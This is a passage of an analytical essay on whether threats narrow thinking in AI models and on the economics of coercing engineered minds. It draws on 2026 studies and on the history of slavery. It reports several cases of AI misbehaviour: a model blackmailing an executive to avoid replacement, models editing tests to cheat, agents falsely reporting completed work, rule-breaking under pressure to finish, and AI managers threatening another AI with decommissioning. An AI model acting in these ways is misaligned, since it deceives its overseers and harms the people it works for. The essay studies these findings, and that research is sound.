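Kumar concludes that the order is the main cause and that the threat matters much less. That is right for most of the models, but the threat more than tripled the loss in DeepSeek V4 Pro and more than doubled it in Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the order did less damage when a threat came with it. Kumar speculates that a threat may put these two models on guard. So a threat that does nothing alone can strengthen or weaken the effect of an order, depending on the model.

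Most of what Kumar calls "cognitive collapse" looks like obedience. DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised every unanswerable question at first, but only 15.7 per cent of them when it faced both the threat and the order. Its accuracy on answerable questions of the same kind rose by about one point. If its reasoning had got worse, it should have done worse on those too. Similarly, a payroll clerk who is ordered to enter hours for every worker might make up a number for someone whose timesheet is missing, even though he can still do the arithmetic.

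The two Claude models barely changed overall, though both got worse at asking for clarification, Haiku by 14 points and Sonnet by 20. Kumar credits the overall stability to Anthropic's use of a written set of principles in training, but the experiment can't separate the effect of those principles from that of everything else Anthropic does differently.

The tasks matter more than the number of records for the question of narrowing. Each task was a single question and answer, and most tested whether a model could recognise that something was missing or wrong. None required the model to keep updating a list in memory, as people do in the n-back task, or to carry out a plan over many steps. The experiment is good evidence that a bare threat does not make models worse at judging what they know, but it provides little evidence about the abilities that threat impairs in people.

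### Strengthening desperation inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic examined what happens inside a model. A language model turns the text it is processing into long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions corresponding to 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

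1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character experiences it.
2. They fed the stories back to the model and averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation that they found in emotionally neutral text.

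To check the results, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which a user reports having taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller. As they raised the dose from safe to life-threatening, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell, although only a number in the message had changed. They call such patterns functional emotions because the patterns influence what the model does, and they say this does not imply that the model feels anything.

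They tested that influence by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activity while it runs. In one test, the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company, whose emails showed that another AI system was about to replace the model and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. An early version of the model, which Anthropic never released, used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they steered the other way.

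Steering also affected cheating. In one task described in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, the model had to write a program that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose with each failed attempt and jumped when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. It subsided once the shortcut worked. Across similar tasks, strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

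These experiments changed which actions the model took, but they did not measure how much information it could keep track of or how far ahead it planned. Blackmail itself takes some planning, since the model has to combine facts from different emails and make a credible demand to the executive. The closest result to worse planning came from steering towards "angry". Moderate steering increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

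Fear may be harder to produce than anger in small models. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and then asked them to name their emotional state. Steering towards anger made "anger" the most likely answer in up to 29 of 88 layers, while steering towards fear made "fear" the most likely answer in at most 7. Steering also changed small models' choices in strategic games, but often in unstable ways that did not match how people respond.

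### Whether anything narrows

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude has functional emotions. When people are afraid, their attention narrows and they decide faster, and the two regard these changes as part of the emotion. They argue that nothing similar can happen in Claude because a language model produces each token with one forward pass, a single run through its network, and the structure of that computation is always the same. They conclude there is "no narrowing of attention" and no lasting change in how the model weighs information.

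A language model's structure is fixed, but its attention can still shift. Attention here is a calculation of how strongly each earlier piece of text influences the next token, and the result depends on the text. In *Polished but Unresolved*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) added notes to the end of Qwen3-14B's instructions. The notes made up 11.9 per cent of the text and received 19.1 per cent of the attention. A threat could similarly draw attention away from the rest of a task, though the experiment did not include one.

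The number of passes can also vary, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in anything from a few lines to many pages. The model that Schneider and colleagues trained on fast games shortened its reasoning as time ran out. A model can therefore plan less by stopping sooner, even though every pass involves the same steps. To test for narrowing, researchers should measure how long a model reasons and how much work it does before it gives up.

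*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. They had models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. The stories contained no emotional words and no cheating. They extracted a direction for a task going badly from the difference between the two kinds of story. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing a test it had been told to leave alone.

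In runs that ended in cheating, activity along this direction rose for about ten turns beforehand and fell soon after the model edited the test. In runs where the model kept failing without cheating, the activity stayed high to the end. Goldenberg and Gross say models lack this kind of lasting change over an episode. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state in Claude, but they point out that a model can refer back to what it represented earlier in the text.

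Steering this state changed how long the model kept trying honest solutions. On one task, strengthening the state raised the rate of cheating from 41 to 87 per cent. The model identified the contradiction in the tests as often as before, but stopped trying honest solutions sooner. On another task, weakening the state by the same amount reduced cheating from 97 to 39 per cent, and in the runs without cheating, the model kept making honest attempts until it reached the submission limit. General test scores hardly changed at these steering strengths. The model therefore seems to have kept its abilities but changed how long it used them, which is closer to reduced planning than to a loss of working memory.

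Weakening the state further did impair the model. At twice the strength, the model stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving a message that the test had failed. Its score on school mathematics problems also fell by 5.8 points. In this model, removing some of the response to failure improved its work, but removing too much also impaired its ability to detect failure.

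These results call for caution. The steering was about ten times as strong as the state's natural rise before cheating. The effect was smaller in Gemma-4-31B, where strengthening the state raised cheating from 42 to 56 per cent. In GPT-OSS-20B, strengthening it did not increase cheating. The models also faced repeated failure rather than threats.

Chen and colleagues studied a related problem in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Their agent planned trips that had to meet many requirements, and it often submitted a polished plan with some of them unmet. They identified an internal state that preceded these submissions and called it late-stage pressure. Steering against it at risky moments raised the rate at which the agent kept working from 28 to 38 per cent. Steering towards it hardly changed that rate.

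A written reminder helped far more. When Chen and colleagues added notes listing the unmet requirements and the next steps, the agent kept working in 87 per cent of cases. The payroll clerk might likewise benefit from a list of the contracts he has yet to check. But "pressure" is the researchers' term, and the agent may simply have lost track of what it still had to do.

These results answer part of the objection by showing that a model's attention can shift and its effort can shrink, even though each pass has a fixed structure. We don't yet know whether a threat has either effect, because none of these experiments measured attention or the length of reasoning with and without a threat.

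### Threats during longer work

Few experiments have tested threats during longer work. Some programmers threaten to replace coding agents in their instructions, hoping the agents will work more thoroughly. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 on nine problems from a real codebase, running each five times per condition. The threatening instructions included "Passive = fired" and "Deliver excellence or be replaced."

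The threatened agent took an average of 30.8 investigative steps per run of nine problems, compared with 27.6 for an agent with no special instructions. It found 42.4 hidden faults, compared with 38.6. WUJI reports that neither difference was statistically significant and concludes that fear does not work. But with five pairs of runs, the test it used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so even a very large effect could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The results are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest loss.

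WUJI also suggests, citing Easterbrook, that fear narrowed the agent's attention. There is no sign of that in the data, since the threatened agent investigated slightly more than the one with no special instructions. A third agent, whose instructions expressed trust in it, took 48 steps and found 48.2 hidden faults. Those instructions also contained a five-step method for finding faults, which may account for the improvement. WUJI both designed the instructions and judged which faults counted as hidden.

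*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of tests that covers newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Nine models did everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and music apps, in runs that averaged 16 turns. The tests included 477 versions of the jobs with some kind of pressure, each paired with a version without it. One kind of pressure was a notice that threatened the agent's eligibility for future work. Others included broken tools and limits on how often the agent could use a service.

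Zhang and colleagues measured whether the agents reported their work honestly. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled users most often, while Claude Opus 5 was not caught doing so in any run that the automated judge could decide. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search allowance, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every email it was supposed to. The overall rates combine six kinds of pressure, so they do not isolate the effect of a threat. They also measure honesty, which can fail while every other ability is intact. Researchers could test for narrowing by comparing the threatened and unthreatened versions of each job for missed steps and shallow planning.

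Pressure to finish a task can also make an agent worse at respecting limits, even without a threat. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models long jobs that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. Making the models more persistent doubled the rate of violations, from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent. When a user questioned the basis of each action before allowing the next, the rate fell back to roughly its original level. As with Kumar's order, the models seem to have given one instruction too much weight.

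### Threats that may not motivate

If a threat does not motivate a model, the model's unchanged accuracy cannot show that a mind can work under threat without losing capacity. Yerkes and Dodson's shocks clearly motivated their mice, so their slower learning on the hard discrimination is informative. In the Wharton test, by contrast, threats neither improved nor reduced accuracy, as one would expect if the models had no stake in the outcome.

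A model's giving in to a threat does not prove that the harm motivates it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in, but others, even strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The paper suggests that the compliance with pointless threats may be due to how rarely such threats appear in the models' training data. If so, a model may comply because people in its training data usually comply, without weighing the harm.

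The blackmail scenario comes closest to a threat that matters to a model, because the model sometimes acted to prevent its replacement. But doing its work well would not have prevented this, and the model used its abilities against the person who threatened it. That fits the objection that a threatened machine may direct its effort at whoever threatens it. The scenario does not show how the threat would have affected an unrelated task, because the model had none to finish.

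A better experiment would first establish that a threat motivates the model and then test whether it impairs performance. Researchers could give an agent a simple payroll and a complicated one, and let it decide how many times to check each before submitting. In one condition they would threaten to replace it if it made a mistake, in another they would promise it a reward, and in a third they would do neither. If the agent checks the simple payroll more often under threat, the threat motivates it. The researchers could then see whether the agent loses track of the complicated payroll, and whether its reasoning gets shorter or turns to the threat.

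## Whether coercion would stay inefficient without the narrowing

If an engineered mind could take a threat seriously and still think as well as before, coercing it would be profitable only if the other costs of forced labour were small. Economists and historians have argued about those costs for decades, mostly in studies of slavery. There, "efficient" usually means profitable for the slaveholder and does not measure what slavery did to the people enslaved.

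### Effort and care

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argued that threats of pain raise workers' effort but reduce their care. On this account, an owner gains by using threats for work that takes mostly effort, such as digging a ditch, but does better with rewards for work that takes mostly care, such as pruning a vine.

Several historical cases fit this pattern. In the mines of colonial Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, slaves did the careful work of extracting precious metal from loose deposits, and their owners freed many of them. Turpentine farms in the American South, where the work mostly required effort, kept using pain for longer after abolition than any other employer except prison gangs.

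Fenoaltea partly attributes the loss of care to anxiety, citing psychologists and economists who held that too much arousal helps physical work but harms mental work. One of them, Tibor Scitovsky, wrote that the stress of battle leaves no more than 20 to 25 per cent of soldiers under attack able to fire their rifles. That figure resembles one published in 1947 by the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall, for which later historians found no proper records. So this part of the argument relies on the same loose idea about arousal that managers took from Yerkes and Dodson. Later experiments give it some support, but they found only a modest average loss of working memory, and nobody knows how much larger the loss would be under threat of flogging.

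Ill will is a separate reason why threats reduce care. A worker who hates his owner may damage things on purpose, and this matters more when he works with valuable things that break easily. Fenoaltea estimates that an American slave in 1860 worked with about $600 worth of land, buildings, animals and tools, and that he could maliciously damage about $200 of it, a quarter of the price of an average slave. In a Roman vineyard, one slave looked after vines that had cost about five times his own price to establish. Fenoaltea suggests that Roman owners might have done better to hire outside gangs for heavy digging, because they would have lost their own slaves' good will by driving them that hard.

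How well coercion works also depends on how easily the work can be supervised. An overseer can see whether a man is digging, but not whether he is cutting the right shoots when he prunes a vine. If the vines do badly, an owner who cannot tell whether the pruning or the weather was to blame will often punish the worker for bad luck. *Slavery and Information* (2013) argues that masters had to offer rewards, including freedom, to slaves whose work they could not easily judge. It reports that these slaves were more likely to gain their freedom both in Rome and in the Atlantic world.

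Only the part of the argument about anxiety depends on threats narrowing thought. The vineyard figures support the part about ill will at least as well, since a slave who is thinking clearly can still ruin a vine out of resentment. The figures also don't show whether anxiety or ill will mattered more in practice, because the damage to the vines would look much the same either way.

### What historians dispute

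Some historians and economists doubt that how workers were treated on the job explains much of slavery's profit. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slave plantations were productive because owners could force people into gang labor that free workers would have refused. According to The Economic Historian's *Slavery Power and Cliometrics* (2020), critics replied that the main advantage was legal ownership, which let owners buy large numbers of workers, move them to places where nobody was available for hire, and send everyone into the fields at harvest. The African Economic History Network's *Theoretical Foundations of the Economics of Slavery* treats enslaved people as capital investments and links slavery's endurance to settlers' shortage of capital. If these critics are right, slavery could have been profitable even where fear made each worker less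 careful.

Civil War Memory's *What Historians Missed about the Baptist Kerfuffle* (2014) quotes Edward Baptist's claim that enslavers weighed the cotton each person picked and adjusted torture to force them to find faster methods. If he is right, severe threats made people more inventive, which is the opposite of narrowing. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, however, attribute most of the rise in picking rates to better varieties of cotton. Even if Baptist is right, cotton picking is a favourable case for coercion because an overseer can weigh the basket every evening.

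The Roman evidence is also disputed. Fenoaltea cites Pliny the Elder, who wrote that farming by chained slaves was very bad, like everything else done by "men without hope". In *Men without hope*, Roth (2011) argues that Roman writers used "chained slave" as a label for anyone whose owner had at some time punished them with chains. Sellers had to disclose this punishment because it lowered the price. On that reading, the passages do not show how Romans worked their slaves.

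Later work keeps Fenoaltea's distinction but relies on it less. Scheidel (2005) treats incentives as one of several conditions for large-scale slavery, along with the type of work and a society's values. *Choice of slavery institutions in Ancient Greece* (2023) compares Athens with Sparta, which treated its slaves, the helots, harshly. It explains the difference partly by whether farming depended more on effort or on care, and partly by the cost of guards and the chances of escape and revolt. The cost of guards would remain without the narrowing, since a calm prisoner needs guarding as much as a frightened one, and perhaps more.

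### Coercing a worker who thinks clearly

Economists have modelled coercion without any narrowing, because their models usually assume that workers reason well. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) proposes a model in which threats make it worse to refuse a job. Suppose a farmhand could get a job elsewhere that is worth 20 to him. If the employer can inflict harm worth 15 on him as he leaves, he will accept terms worth as little as 5.

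Coercion increases effort in this model. The employer motivates a farmhand by paying for success, so a farmhand who works harder has to be paid more often. Threats let the employer pay less for each success, which saves him more when he wants more effort. But coercion always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker, because it is a costly way of transferring welfare from the worker to the employer. Removing the narrowing could therefore make coercion more profitable for the employer, but not efficient.

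The model also gives a reason, unrelated to anxiety, why coercion is rare in careful, skilled work. Employers coerce productive workers more, so workers avoid learning skills that are useful only to their present employer. An engineered mind might not be able to avoid such skills, since its designers could install them, but it could still hide them. A payroll program, for example, has a reason to spend two hours on a one-hour job if finishing early means getting twice as much work the next day under threat of deletion.

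Workers with poor alternatives to their current job fare worst. Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, used a related model to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat children but not adults. An engineered mind that runs only on its owner's computers has no other job to go to, so by this reasoning it would be an obvious target for coercion.

Four costs of coercion would remain even if threats stopped narrowing thought:

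- **Watching the worker.** This could become much cheaper, because an owner can record everything a program does and run it again to check. Checking is harder when the work is too long or too difficult for the owner to understand.
- **Hidden knowledge.** A threatened worker gains by keeping quiet about faster methods, spare capacity and other people's mistakes.
- **Sabotage.** Designers might be able to leave out spite, but a mind that wants to avoid harm may still damage whatever lets its owner harm it.
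- **Faked results.** If the punishment is for reporting failure, a false report of success avoids it just as well as real success, provided nobody checks.

The last problem may already occur in artificial minds, since strengthening the "desperate" direction in Claude made it cheat more often on programming tasks. This was an internal change rather than a threat, but it shows that a system can remain able to work and use that ability to produce something that only looks like work.

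### A worked comparison

Suppose a paid worker produces work worth 100 and costs 50, leaving the employer 50. A threatened worker costs only 30, including guards and upkeep, and produces

100 × c × h

where c is the share of capacity that the worker keeps under threat and h is the share of the work done honestly. Thought that the worker diverts to the threatener counts as lost capacity. The figures are invented.

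| Worker | c | h | Output | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 1 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Threatened, with narrowing | 0.7 | 0.9 | 63 | 30 | 33 |
| Threatened, without narrowing | 1 | 0.9 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Threatened, without narrowing, less honest | 1 | 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Willing and engineered | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

In this example, narrowing makes coercion less profitable than paying wages. Without it, the employer earns 60 from the threatened worker instead of 33, and prefers threats to wages. That advantage is fragile, because coercion beats paying only if c × h is above 0.8. Even a worker who keeps all of their capacity must therefore do more than 80 per cent of the work honestly.

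The formula also treats dishonest work as worthless, but it may do harm. If a payroll clerk leaves an entry blank, somebody will notice, but an invented number may go out as wages. Suppose each unit of dishonest work does as much damage as a unit of honest work does good. The threatened worker with c = 1 and h = 0.9 then nets 90 − 10 − 30 = 50, the same as the paid worker.

The values of c and h are also not independent. A person who keeps their full mental capacity can plan a payroll better, but can also plan better lies. If the end of narrowing raised c from 0.7 to 1 but reduced h from 0.9 to anything below 0.63, the coercer would earn less than before. Narrowing may therefore have protected coercers by making their victims worse at working against them. How far h would fall depends mostly on how well the coercer can check the work. It could stay near 1 for sorting a list, which is easy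 to check, but fall a long way for a research report.

### Building willingness instead

The last row of the table is an objection to coercing engineered minds at all. A designer who can choose what a mind wants could make one that wants to do the work. If running that mind takes 10, it nets 90, while a threatened worker who kept all their capacity and never cheated would net only 70.

Part of that gap comes from the assumed costs, but the argument does not depend on them. Suppose the threatened mind also costs 10 to run. Its owner still has to pay for safeguards against escape and fraud, and still loses any work it does dishonestly. So if designers can make a mind truly willing at no extra expense, threatening it can never be more profitable. Threats also work only on a mind that wants to avoid harm, and a designer skilled enough to create that desire on purpose could presumably create an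 interest in payroll work.

The objection is weaker if willingness is expensive to build or hard to verify. The expense matters less when owners can copy the minds. If building willingness costs 1 million, and each willing worker then earns 90 per period instead of the 60 a threatened worker earns, about 33,000 workers would recover the cost in one period.

Verifying that a mind is willing is the harder problem, because it may seem willing during testing and then neglect the work or use its owner's computers for something else. At a cost of 10, a supposedly willing mind that did only 60 per cent of its work honestly would net 50, less than the threatened worker's 60. It would have to do 70 per cent to break even. Present methods of training AI systems shape their goals imperfectly, and a system may also pick up an unintended aversion to being shut down. An owner who distrusts such a system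 might use that aversion to threaten it. But if the owner can't tell whether the system is willing, they will also struggle to tell whether it is honest under threat.

Obedience may not require threats. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which researchers gave language models roles such as manager and employee. Models in junior roles gave way more readily to their superiors' arguments and complied more often with their unsafe requests. Because rank alone had this effect, a threat would have less to add.

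### Who might threaten anyway

A person who uses a mind built by someone else may be unable to change its goals. A business that rents a language model cannot retrain it, but it can add "or be replaced" to the instructions. Such threats take almost no effort, so people may keep making them even if the benefit is tiny or imaginary, as some programmers do with coding agents.

Emulated people are a more serious case because they would already have human fears. Their owners could choose whom to copy but would not have designed their wishes. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, with competition pushing wages close to the cost of running them. An owner would then save little by coercing them. Fenoaltea makes the same point about human labour, arguing that there is no point in owning workers who produce no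 more than they need to survive. The incentive to coerce would be stronger during a shortage of good emulations, when a free one could demand high pay.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether the most efficient digital workers would enjoy their work, and does not assume that they would. Such workers might therefore not be well off even without threats. Bostrom also raises the possibility that a powerful AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds to pressure someone who cares about them. The victims in that case do no work, so how well they can think does not matter to the threatener, and the argument that coercion spoils careful work does not apply.

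Writers on suffering risks (risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any in history) take this kind of threat seriously. Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some other goal from suffering that someone causes deliberately, for instance out of hatred or sadism. Baumann and David Althaus have also written about the danger of malevolent people gaining power over advanced technology. A cruel owner might accept a net of 33 when 90 was available, because the harm is part of what he wants. This would put him at a disadvantage only if he had competitors.

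### AI managers that threaten

People could also keep using threats out of habit, and so could AI systems that learned from human writing. Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) built Manager Coercion Bench to measure how readily an AI system threatens another that refuses to work. Each of six models played an employee at a data analytics company who needed a small task done, such as tidying a spreadsheet, by an AI worker called Atlas. The instructions mentioned that Atlas would be decommissioned if it didn't deliver. Atlas, usually played by Claude Haiku 4.5, politely refused every time.

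The model could send Atlas another message, report the task as done, or report that it had failed. The researchers scored its messages on a nine-step scale, from rewording the request to threatening Atlas's existence. They did not instruct the model to pressure Atlas. Each model attempted ten tasks, three times each, in each version of the test.

In the basic version, the model was Atlas's equal and had no stated authority. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 generally only reworded the request, and made one such threat in 60 conversations. GPT-5.2 moved from moderate pressure to threats within four turns. DeepSeek threatened Atlas in nearly every conversation but often went back to polite requests afterwards.

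Authority made threats more common. When the models could not see the scale, the four models that made threats did so in 109 of 240 conversations as equals and 166 of 240 as managers. Gemini was the exception, since it already threatened Atlas in most conversations as an equal.

These results show a readiness to threaten, but they do not show whether threats work. Atlas always refused, so no amount of pressure could have succeeded, and the test did not measure the quality of work done under threat. Some of the messages may also have been less hostile than their scores suggest. Anthony Ozerov, commenting on the study, quotes a message telling Atlas that it would be replaced if it kept refusing, and points out that this could be a helpful warning, since the instructions said the same. He also supports the researchers' idea of giving the manager a tool that really deletes Atlas, to see whether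 the manager would carry out the threat.

Some models may also have been role-playing. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek suspected a test in 10 of 30 conversations when it was a manager and in 4 of 30 when it was an equal, but it threatened Atlas about as often in both roles. The six models are no longer the newest, and the researchers have since tested others, including Claude Opus 5.

The benchmark also provides some evidence that a threat can make one model fake results much more often while leaving another unaffected. In some versions, the instructions warned the managing model that it would be taken off the account if the task was not completed, and gave it no way to report failure. Gemini and Grok each falsely claimed success in about two-thirds of these conversations. Without the warning, Gemini did so in only 5 of 30, while Grok's rate stayed about the same.

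Giving the models an explicit way to report failure had a larger and more consistent effect. False claims fell to none in 30 conversations for Grok and one in 30 for Gemini. An employer who pays for honest effort can easily offer that option, but a coercer who punishes failure cannot offer it in the same way, because admitting failure would expose the worker to punishment.
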